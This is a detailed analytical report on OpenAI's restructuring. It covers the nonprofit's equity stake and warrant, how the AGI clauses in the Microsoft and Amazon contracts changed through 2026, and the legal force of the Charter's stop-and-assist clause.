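The New York Times later obtained the nonprofit's tax filing for 2025, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces the newspaper's account. The nonprofit began the year with about $14 million on hand. On 31 December it reported $140.2 billion in equity and another $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares. It was by then the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

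Since then OpenAI has sold new shares, which reduces the nonprofit's percentage unless it buys some of them. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation included the new money, the new investors received about 14% of the company and the nonprofit's share fell from 26% to about 22%. The round that began in November 2026 was for at most $20 billion and would reduce the nonprofit's share by less than half a percentage point.

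| Date | Value of the nonprofit's shares | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | About $130 billion | 26% of the company, according to OpenAI |
| 31 December 2025 | $140.2 billion, plus $26.8 billion in share rights | The nonprofit's tax filing, via Slashdot |
| September 2026 | Close to $200 billion | Not For Private Gain |
| November 2026 | About $275 billion | Estimate: 22% of the $1.25 trillion reported by Nairametrics |

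The November estimate assumes that the nonprofit bought no shares and that OpenAI issued no other shares. Issuing stock to employees would lower the percentage further. Dilution has not made the nonprofit poorer so far, because the company's value has risen much faster than the number of its shares. But the valuation comes from unnamed sources and could fall. According to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), the company first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

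OpenAI has suggested that several AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity, which could also reduce the nonprofit's stake. Not For Private Gain (2026) warned that OpenAI had not said whether it would issue new shares for this or hand over existing ones, possibly the nonprofit's. If it used the nonprofit's shares, the nonprofit would give up equity for a concession that benefits every other shareholder.

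### The warrant

A warrant is a contractual right to buy shares later at a set price. OpenAI says this one expires after fifteen years, and the further the share price is above the tenfold milestone at that point, the more shares the nonprofit receives. OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

A tenfold rise in fifteen years requires the share price to grow by nearly 17% a year. At closing, that rise corresponded to a company value of $5 trillion. OpenAI has since issued more shares, so the company would have to be worth more for each share to reach the same price. On the same assumptions as before, the required value after the 2026 rounds is about $5.9 trillion.

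Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the milestone rewards haste. Whether it does depends partly on when OpenAI measures the price. OpenAI's explanation suggests that only the price at expiry counts. If so, the nonprofit gains nothing if the company reaches the milestone early, but it would still lose money if a long pause for safety kept the company below the milestone in 2040.

The value of the warrant is hard to judge. Obsolete quotes a report by The Information that the nonprofit could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" if OpenAI's value reached $5 trillion. That fits poorly with OpenAI's explanation. If the nonprofit had to pay the milestone price for its shares, the right to buy them would be worth almost nothing when the price reached the milestone. Perhaps it can buy them for less, but OpenAI has not said so.

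The $26.8 billion in share rights on the tax filing is probably an estimate of the warrant's value at the end of 2025, since the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) describes the rights as warrants. If so, the warrant added about a fifth to the value of the nonprofit's shares. A stock market listing might show whether this is right, because companies going public normally disclose large claims on their shares. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026. The company has since delayed the listing.

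### A worked example

The total of the caps is unknown, so this example is illustrative. Let V be all the value OpenAI ever has to distribute, and let C be the most that investors and employees could collect under their caps. With the caps, the nonprofit gets max(0, V − C), which is whatever is left after investors and employees collect C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. With 26% of the shares, it gets 0.26V.

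The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74. If C is $1 trillion, V is then about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit does better with shares if V is lower than that, and better with the cap if V is higher.

The table also includes a second version of the cap, in which C has grown 20% a year for ten years to $6.2 trillion.

| Value to distribute (V) | Nonprofit's amount with cap, C = $1 trillion | Nonprofit's amount with cap, C = $6.2 trillion | Nonprofit's amount with 26% of shares |
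|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0 | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $0 | $1.3 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $29 trillion | $23.8 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

At $5 trillion, the comparison depends on whether the cap rises. The nonprofit would have received $2.7 trillion more under a fixed cap than it gets from its shares, but it would have received nothing under a cap that had risen for ten years. The risen cap becomes the better deal for the nonprofit only above about $8.4 trillion. At $30 trillion, either cap is far better for the nonprofit than its shares.

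The example leaves out the warrant, the dilution of the shares and the nonprofit's earlier 2%. With the diluted stake of 22%, the two deals are equal at about $1.28 trillion instead of $1.35 trillion. The example also treats all the caps as one, but each investor had its own. The nonprofit might therefore have received some money from early investors who had reached their caps while later investors were still collecting.

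### Did the nonprofit give away the largest windfalls?

Critics say the nonprofit sold its most valuable asset. Obsolete cites Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, who has estimated that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. On his assumptions about OpenAI's share, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit most of the rest. Microsoft now owns about 27% of the shares, before dilution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that OpenAI may be among the worst-performing nonprofits in history from the public's point of view.

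A figure like $30.9 trillion deserves little weight, but the critics' argument doesn't depend on its being likely. Suppose, again as an illustration, that C is $1 trillion and that OpenAI will distribute either $1 trillion or $20 trillion. If the chance of the larger amount is 2%, the nonprofit can expect an average of $380 billion with the cap and about $359 billion with 26% of the shares, so the cap is worth more even at those odds. OpenAI's leaders have talked about AGI as though the chance of enormous success were far higher than 2%.

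The warrant recovers some of the loss, but apparently not much. If the company were worth $5 trillion, a few hundred billion dollars in extra stock would not close the $2.7 trillion gap between a fixed cap and the shares. The shares and warrant might be the better deal at that value only if the caps had risen for years, as the press reports suggest they would have.

Mowshowitz makes a different argument about price. According to Obsolete's summary, he thinks control of the company was worth 20% to 40% of the PBC, before counting any profits above the caps. This was a stronger objection to the December 2024 plan than to the final deal, in which the nonprofit sold only some of its control. But the nonprofit did lose the right to manage the business solely for the mission, which a buyer would normally pay for.

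### Does equity pay earlier and in more outcomes?

Bret Taylor (2025) defended the exchange mainly on timing, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks, and its resources would grow as the company grew.

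He had a point, because a charity that wanted to spend money soon could not use the right to profits above the caps. OpenAI was far from having profits to share. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts, verified by the Financial Times, in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. But the nonprofit can sell some of its shares to pay for grants even while OpenAI is losing money. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, accepts that the stake allows the nonprofit to begin spending sooner.

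Shares also pay the nonprofit in more outcomes than the cap would have. If OpenAI becomes just a large, profitable company, or if competitors take most of the gains from AGI, the nonprofit still owns a fifth or more of a valuable company, while under the cap it might have received nothing. Even at the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a fixed cap of $1 trillion on investors' returns would entitle the nonprofit to $250 billion, slightly less than the estimated value of its shares.

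Another argument for taking money now rests on OpenAI's earlier warning that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. If money becomes much less important, the nonprofit was wise to exchange a distant fortune for a smaller one that it could spend on preparing for AGI. But the same uncertainty can support the critics. If AGI did most of the world's work, its owners might receive most of the world's income, and Altman's reason for the cap was that no single group of investors should have so much.

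Taylor said the nonprofit can now act before AGI arrives, but that argument also requires it to spend the money, and it has started slowly. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of its assets. Not For Private Gain points out that a private foundation would have to spend 5%, which would be about $10 billion on a stake of $200 billion. By December the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT Home. Taylor's announcement gave no timetable for the $25 billion.

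### What the outside advisers reviewed

OpenAI says that the nonprofit's board received advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Its public description does not name the advisers or give their valuation of what the nonprofit gave up. Because the nonprofit and the PBC share nearly all their directors, the quality of the outside advice matters more than usual.

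Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had Moelis & Company as her own financial adviser, while the California Attorney General relied on OpenAI's statement that the deal was fair or reasonable "from a financial point of view".

Advisers on mergers use the same phrase in a narrow sense. They compare the value of what a party gives with the value of what it gets, often relying on the company's own forecasts. They do not usually ask whether the party could have got a better deal or should have refused to sell. Those questions matter a great deal for a charity, because its directors are supposed to serve its purpose and not only to get a reasonable price for its property.

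Even the narrow question was unusually hard to answer here. Advisers can value an ordinary business from its profits and the prices of similar companies. But the nonprofit was selling a claim that would pay out mainly in extreme outcomes, so its value depended on how likely the advisers thought those outcomes were. In the illustration with $1 trillion and $20 trillion, an adviser who put the chance of the larger amount at 1% would conclude that the nonprofit gained from the exchange, but at 3% the same calculation would show a loss.

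Not For Private Gain said it would welcome the deal if the shares and the warrant together were worth about as much as the nonprofit's old stake and its right to profits above the caps, based on the financial projections OpenAI had shown to investors. It called this unlikely and asked OpenAI to publish the warrant's terms.

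## What happened to the terms that kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence?

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms twice in six months. In October 2025 they extended Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI and agreed that a panel of outside experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. In April 2026 they ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft can now use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 however capable they become, so the nonprofit can no longer keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence by declaring that OpenAI has reached it. The press also linked part of Amazon's 2026 investment in OpenAI to AGI, but Amazon left the relevant definition out of its public filing.

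| Version | Trigger | Who decided | Consequence for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | A system meets the Charter's definition of AGI | The nonprofit's board | Its licence does not cover AGI |
| 2023 agreement, according to press reports | OpenAI's systems can also generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | It loses access to AGI, though reports conflict |
| October 2025 agreement | OpenAI declares AGI and the panel verifies it | OpenAI, then the panel | It loses exclusivity, its revenue share and research rights, but keeps models and products through 2032 |
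| April 2026 amendment | None announced | No one | It keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and a capped revenue share through 2030 |

### A licence that stopped at AGI

The 2019 contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as the Charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a repost of an item from The Verge. Its definition therefore had the same gaps.

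The licence let Microsoft build OpenAI's models into its own products and sell them to its cloud customers. If the nonprofit's board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have kept its claim to a capped return, but the nonprofit could have refused to sell the new system or offered it on terms that suited the mission. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined the board handing investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity.

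It is less clear whether Microsoft would have kept its rights to the older models. Willison describes a clause that would have voided all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, whereas the exclusion described on OpenAI's website covered only AGI itself.

Some Microsoft executives never wanted the clause, which they considered "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism. Microsoft accepted it anyway because it was so far behind on AI in 2019. The executives' doubts about enforcement were reasonable, because a court would have had to apply that loose definition if Microsoft had disputed a declaration.

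The clause still gave OpenAI bargaining power, because Microsoft could not be sure of winning a dispute over an AGI declaration. The same sources said that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, so the claim would have been weak under the contract's definition. But Microsoft would have faced a long lawsuit while its rights to the models in its products were in doubt. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration and that the issue had raised tensions between the companies.

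### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a second test for AGI in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion.

The evidence for this is good but indirect. The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, and neither company has published the 2023 agreement. Other coverage, such as The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* and heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, is based on the same report. The Wall Street Journal's sources provide some separate support, describing a category called "sufficient AGI" that also depended on how much OpenAI's models could generate.

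According to heise online, a model would count as AGI once it generated $100 billion in profit. The Information's wording is looser, requiring only the ability to generate profits, which a system could have before it earned them. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so under a test based on actual profits, no model would have counted as AGI for many years. Under a test based on ability, OpenAI could have used forecasts to argue that a model qualified, and Microsoft could have disputed them.

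The Decoder describes the profit test as an addition to the capability test, so a system would have had to pass both. If OpenAI had built a system that could do most human work, but competition had kept its price low, the system would have met the Charter's definition of AGI but might not have met the contract's. Microsoft would then have kept its rights to the system.

The profit test also tied the exclusion of AGI to the cap on investors' returns. In 2019 these were separate promises, and the nonprofit could in principle have withheld AGI long before any investor reached the cap. Under the 2023 terms, a system did not count as AGI until OpenAI could pay its earliest investors the maximum return. The nonprofit therefore lost much of its discretion two years before the restructuring, in a contract the public had not seen.

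According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, while heise online reported that Microsoft would lose access at AGI. These accounts are hard to reconcile without the contract. If Microsoft's access up to 2030 had no exception for AGI, the exclusion of AGI from its licence was already much weaker than OpenAI's website suggested.

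### October 2025: an expert panel and a longer licence

On 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI announced its new structure, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the main terms of a new agreement. Microsoft supported the recapitalization and in return received much firmer rights to OpenAI's technology.

Under the agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI's board no longer held the power alone, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* pointed out. The announcement attributes the declaration only to "OpenAI" and doesn't specify the nonprofit's board, so it is unclear whether the nonprofit kept even the power to make the declaration.

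The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members, what evidence it would see or whether either company could appeal. In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, which Willison quotes, they said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, without giving the definition. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the panel would have applied the Charter's definition, the profit test or both.

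The panel could only check a declaration made by OpenAI. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, the terms that depended on AGI would not have changed.

The table below lists those terms and what the companies announced about each six months later. An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.

| Term | October 2025 agreement, before AGI | October 2025 agreement, after AGI | April 2026 amendment |
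|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Exclusive | Continues through 2032, no longer exclusive | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
| Rights to research | Through 2030 at the latest | End when the panel verifies AGI | Not mentioned |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through an API | Exclusive to Azure | Exclusivity ends | Any cloud, with products shipping first on Azure |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue paid to Microsoft | Continues | Ends when the panel verifies AGI | Continues through 2030, up to a total cap |
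| Microsoft's use of OpenAI technology to develop AGI | Compute thresholds apply | No thresholds announced | Not mentioned |

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). On its 2025 revenue, that would be about $2.6 billion. If the panel had verified a declaration of AGI, the payments would have ended and OpenAI could have sold its models through Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. An independent panel was a sensible way to settle this, although the companies would have had to choose its members with both interests in mind.

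Microsoft would have lost far less from a declaration of AGI than before, because its licence to models and products would continue through 2032 regardless. Only its rights to research, which the two companies defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, would have ended early. That definition excluded model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft would keep all of these, so it could have gone on running and selling the AGI system after a verified declaration.

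The research category also included models intended only for internal use or research. A company that had built AGI might well keep its best system for its own researchers, at least for a while. Verification of AGI would have ended Microsoft's research rights to such a system, which is the closest the October agreement came to the original exclusion. Those rights were due to end after 2030 in any case.

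The companies also agreed that Microsoft could "now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", which implies that the earlier contract had restricted Microsoft from doing so. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, the models would be subject to computing-power thresholds. The companies described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so the thresholds were unlikely to constrain Microsoft's work at first.

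OpenAI got more commercial freedom in return. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, release certain models with open weights, and serve US national security customers on any cloud. It also kept its consumer hardware out of Microsoft's licence, but agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

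The nonprofit lost its exclusive control over AGI, and with it the power to reserve AGI for public use or make Microsoft negotiate for it on the nonprofit's terms. Under the 2019 agreement, the nonprofit's board could remove a system from Microsoft's licence by finding that the system was AGI. The October terms would let Microsoft keep its licence to such a system even if OpenAI declared AGI and every member of the panel agreed.

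The only limit the companies announced on Microsoft's use of post-AGI models was "appropriate safety guardrails", which they did not define. They also have not published the contract terms that determine whether the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could keep an unreleased model from Microsoft.

### April 2026: payments that do not depend on AGI

The October agreement came under strain when OpenAI made a deal with Amazon in February 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that follows the company, reported that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. In a joint statement that month, OpenAI and Microsoft said their contract had always allowed such collaborations. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, where the model keeps no memory of a request after answering it. The technology news site GeekWire explained that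 Amazon and OpenAI were building a service in which AI agents remember earlier work.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an amended agreement (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to an undisclosed total.

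The announcement does not contain the word AGI. Willison, The Verge and Directions on Microsoft all inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause had ended. They are clearly right that the clause no longer applies to the payments. Exclusivity can't end at AGI either, because it has already ended, and the licence already covered post-AGI models.

The inference is less certain for research, because the companies did not announce what had happened to Microsoft's research rights or to the compute thresholds. If the October terms on research survived, a declaration of AGI verified by the panel could still end those rights before the end of 2030. But no major commercial term that the companies announced in April depends on AGI.

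According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, which had helped its cloud sales early in the AI boom. In return, it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells. OpenAI gained access to customers on competing clouds, including Amazon's and potentially Google's.

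The revenue share also now ends in 2030, whenever AGI arrives. Under the October terms, it would have ended when the panel verified AGI, whether that was in 2028 or in the 2030s. Leaving aside the cap on the total, Microsoft gains from the change if AGI comes before the end of 2030, and OpenAI gains if it comes later. Both companies can plan their finances without agreeing on what AGI is.

The nonprofit had less to lose in April than in October, because the trigger that the companies removed from the payments would have saved OpenAI money but would not have kept AGI from Microsoft. As a large shareholder in the PBC, the nonprofit may even gain from a limit on those payments. But the change removed the main practical reason for anyone to establish formally that AGI had arrived. OpenAI can still announce AGI whenever it likes, but doing so would no longer change who may sell its models or how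 much of its revenue goes to Microsoft.

The two companies could rewrite their contract by agreement, so no outsider had an obvious way to prevent either change. The California memorandum was in force by April 2026 and requires 21 days' notice of some changes, but not of amendments to a commercial contract.

### Did Amazon's investment depend on AGI?

In February 2026 the press reported that OpenAI was negotiating another contract with an AGI trigger, this one in OpenAI's favour. Amazon planned to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion upfront. The other $35 billion would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

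They signed two days later. Amazon announced that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing that US companies use to tell investors about important events, lists the conditions as a US stock market listing and "specified milestones". Amazon had to buy the remaining shares when the first of these occurred, but could buy them earlier.

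The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), is public but heavily redacted, and the published text does not mention AGI. It obliges Amazon to buy all the remaining shares five business days after OpenAI notifies it of a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon redacted the definition of that event, as well as the definition of a "Specified Event", which could delay or end its obligation.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described the alternative to a listing as a "technological milestone", which is consistent with The Information's report. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and GeekWire took this to mean that Amazon's contract had no AGI clause. But his statement and The Information's report could both be true, because he was ruling out terms that stop at AGI, like those in the Microsoft deal, whereas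 The Information had described a payment that would start at AGI.

Amazon's filing confirms that milestones could trigger the $35 billion investment. Press reports say one of those milestones is AGI, but no public document confirms this or shows how the contract would define the term.

If the reports are correct, the trigger gave OpenAI a large incentive to conclude that it had reached AGI. Between February and April 2026, declaring AGI might have brought OpenAI $35 billion from Amazon and, once the panel had verified the declaration, ended its payments to Microsoft. That assumes the two contracts used similar definitions of AGI, which nobody outside the companies can check. The public would have had no say in either case. Only Amazon and OpenAI can amend the Amazon commitment, and the contract expressly bars anyone else from enforcing it.

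Amazon completed the investment by the end of July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon did not explain why it had paid the remaining money, and OpenAI had not gone public. OpenAI's confidential draft prospectus did not oblige Amazon to pay, because the contract requires a public filing. Probably either OpenAI reached the undisclosed milestone or Amazon decided to buy early. Amazon was free to buy early at any time, so its payment is not evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI by any definition.

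The milestone, whatever it was, no longer affects Amazon's commitment, which ended automatically once Amazon had paid in full. SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia planned to invest $30 billion each in the same round, in three instalments, according to Reuters. Amazon did not attach the round's share purchase agreement to its filing, so the filing does not show whether any other investor's money depended on AGI.

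## Does the promise to stop competing and assist a rival still bind OpenAI?

The stop-and-assist clause is still in the Charter, although the press reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had dropped it. It binds OpenAI only weakly. The PBC has to publish the Charter and may have to follow it, but the PBC's certificate of incorporation does not contain the clause. The wording also lets OpenAI decide whether a rival qualifies, when the promise takes effect and how much help it owes. An attorney general could cite the clause as evidence that OpenAI had neglected its mission, but would struggle to get a court to make the company assist a rival.

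### What the clause asks of OpenAI

OpenAI promised in the Charter's passage on long-term safety to "stop competing" with and "start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close" to building AGI "before we do". The company left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and gave one example of when the promise might take effect.

The rival must be both value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI defined neither term and named nobody to apply them, so in practice it would judge its own competitor, with a strong financial reason to decide that it doesn't qualify. The word "project" is broad enough to include a company, a government programme or a university group.

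OpenAI has since described its competitors in terms that would make it easy to reject them as not value-aligned. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), OpenAI warned that AGI might end up with for-profit companies "that lack a charitable mission", and it gave xAI, Meta and Google as examples of its competition. If a project needs a charitable mission to be value-aligned, none of those three qualifies. It would be fairer to ask how carefully a rival tests its systems and who would benefit from them, but the Charter doesn't require OpenAI to do so.

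To explain "comes close", OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Because this is only an example, OpenAI could require a 90% chance within six months, or act much earlier, and still be consistent with the Charter. OpenAI also didn't say whose forecast would count, which matters because forecasts of AGI differ by decades.

The phrase "before we do" could mean that the rival must be ahead of OpenAI, or only that it must get close to AGI before OpenAI has built it. Suppose OpenAI has a 70% chance of building AGI within two years and a careful rival has a 60% chance. Under the first meaning, OpenAI has no obligation to the rival. Under the second, OpenAI must stop competing and assist the rival, even though OpenAI is ahead. The first meaning is more natural, but it makes the promise least useful in a close race, when both laboratories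 would be most tempted to cut safety tests short. The clause also doesn't cover a rival that gets close first and then falls behind.

"Stop competing" could apply to research, hiring, buying computing power or selling products. OpenAI's stated worry was a rushed race in "late-stage AGI development", so the most sensible reading is that it must stop training more capable models but may keep selling its existing ones. The promise covers competition with only one project, so OpenAI could argue that it still had to compete with everyone else and needed more capable models to do so.

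"Start assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to a full merger. OpenAI had a merger in mind in 2019, but that would be much harder now that Microsoft holds a licence to its models through 2032. The rival would also have to want the help, and competition authorities would probably examine any deal in which one leading AI company agreed to stop competing with another.

Leaving the specifics to later agreements makes the promise harder to enforce. Lawyers call this an agreement to agree, and courts are often reluctant to enforce one because they can't tell what terms the two sides would have settled on. OpenAI and a rival could also negotiate honestly and still fail to reach a deal. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish any information it had about how it would carry out the promise.

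Still, some conduct would clearly breach the promise. Suppose OpenAI had publicly praised a rival's safety work, and its own forecasts put the rival one year from AGI and OpenAI three years away. If OpenAI then refused even to talk to that rival, it would be breaking its promise under any fair interpretation.

### Did OpenAI drop the clause in April 2026?

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) listed five principles that guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not mention the Charter or any promise to step aside for a rival.

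Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* for Euronews, treated the post as a new version of the 2018 document and reported that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also described Altman as rewriting the company's principles, but did not discuss the clause. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* instead presented the post as an attempt to reaffirm the founding mission two days before opening arguments in the Musk trial.

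Desmarais was right that Altman's post doesn't contain the promise, but OpenAI hadn't necessarily withdrawn it. OpenAI still had the full clause on its Charter page on 16 August 2026, almost four months after the post, and Not For Private Gain reported in September that it was still there. Altman had also promised in the post to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", so if he had meant to repeal the company's best-known promise about AGI, he should have announced it.

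OpenAI therefore has two published sets of principles, and Altman didn't explain in his post how they relate. Not For Private Gain says the company has given little public indication of how it now views the clause.

The closest passage in the post concerns resilience. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the clause in that OpenAI might pause over any serious safety or social problem, whether or not a rival was ahead. But Altman wrote only that he expects this to happen, and OpenAI would then return to its own work, whereas the clause commits it to helping someone else finish first.

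Altman's wider argument also conflicts with the clause. He wants control of very powerful AI to be spread among many people, and Desmarais quotes a blog post from the same month in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold. If OpenAI lent its researchers and computers to the leading project, that project would become more powerful. A director who wanted to refuse could quote Altman or the Charter itself, in which OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The clause rests on the assumption that a rushed race is the greater danger. That was a reasonable view in 2018 and may still be right, but Altman now puts much more emphasis on the danger of concentrated power.

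### What the attorneys general obtained

Before the recapitalization, the Charter was part of a contract, the operating agreement of OpenAI's old for-profit company. Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the agreement, under which the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit managed the company and answered to the two attorneys general, and the group argued that this arrangement let them enforce the Charter.

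It had asked for the same priority in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The certificate contains the mission, but the attorneys general accepted much less for the Charter.

| Text | Provision on the Charter |
|---|---|
| Operating agreement of the old for-profit company | The mission and the Charter's principles come before profit |
| California memorandum, paragraph 4 | The PBC "will publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it "will use to execute the Mission" |
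| Delaware Department of Justice's summary | Keeping the mission includes "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter |
| PBC's certificate of incorporation | None |

Publication is the only action that California's paragraph 4 plainly requires. The remaining words describe the Charter and closely follow the line at the top of OpenAI's Charter page, which introduces the principles "we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". The drafters made one important change, replacing "we use" with "the PBC will use", which sounds more like a promise about the future.

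The Delaware Department of Justice put more emphasis on conduct, listing the PBC's use of the principles among the commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings had secured. However, this wording comes from a press release that only summarises her formal statement. Not For Private Gain cites paragraph 3 of the Delaware statement and paragraph 4 of the California memorandum for the same phrase about the principles the PBC "will use", so the two states' actual terms may be closer than the press release suggests.

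### Does the PBC have to follow the Charter or only publish it?

The narrowest interpretation is that the PBC only has to keep the Charter on its website. This fits the grammar of the California paragraph, and even the critics sometimes treat the condition this way. When Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, it summarised the requirement as publishing the Charter and marked OpenAI compliant because the page was still up.

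OpenAI had already been publishing the Charter for seven years, so it would be strange for an attorney in Jennings's office to call a promise to keep it online a key concession. Such a promise might have had some value, because OpenAI's December 2024 plan did not mention the Charter and the new PBC might have ignored it. But officials who had spent a year reviewing the restructuring presumably wanted the principles to affect how the company behaved.

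That supports a second interpretation, in which the PBC must also follow the Charter. The words "will use" and the structure of the California memorandum also support it. Paragraph 4 is one of the representations OpenAI made to the California Attorney General, who agreed not to object "in reliance on" them and on the understanding that OpenAI would implement them. If the PBC adopted different principles, OpenAI would have misled him about how the PBC would pursue the mission, even if paragraph 4 is only a description.

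A duty to "use" the Charter's principles is weaker than a duty to "obey" them. The PBC's directors could say that they had used all four principles and given the most weight to technical leadership, under which OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The stop-and-assist clause also leaves them discretion over which rivals count as value-aligned, so they could decide in good faith that none did and say that they had followed the clause exactly.

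The Charter can also serve as evidence of what the mission means, regardless of the grammar of paragraph 4. The mission alone doesn't specify what directors should do if another laboratory is about to build AGI first. In the Charter, OpenAI said it would consider the mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". A court or attorney general could therefore conclude that the mission sometimes requires OpenAI to stop competing.

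OpenAI has not always described its mission this way. In its 2025 letter to California, it referred at one point to "its mission to build AGI that benefits all of humanity", and said that being overtaken by better-funded companies would threaten that mission. If the mission is to build AGI, OpenAI can never serve it by stopping its own work to assist a rival. Not For Private Gain has objected that the mission is to ensure a good outcome whether or not OpenAI builds AGI, and both the certificate and the Charter support the group's reading.

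OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that the Charter is irrelevant to the mission, because it relied on the Charter in the same letter for the text of its mission and its definition of AGI. But it also quoted the Charter's sentence about staying on the cutting edge, and its lawyers could quote it again. An attorney general could cite the Charter as evidence that standing aside can serve the mission, but that wouldn't prove that OpenAI must stand aside in a particular case.

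The interpretation that treats the Charter as evidence has the firmest legal basis of the three. A duty to follow the Charter is plausible, especially given Delaware's summary, but the texts are too ambiguous to confirm it. The memorandum's section on disputes sends any disagreement between OpenAI and California about paragraph 4 to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

### Can OpenAI edit the Charter?

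The Charter has no amendment procedure. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that the Charter would guide it "throughout" the development of AGI, which suggests the document was meant to last, but the company did not promise to leave the text unchanged or to consult anyone before changing it.

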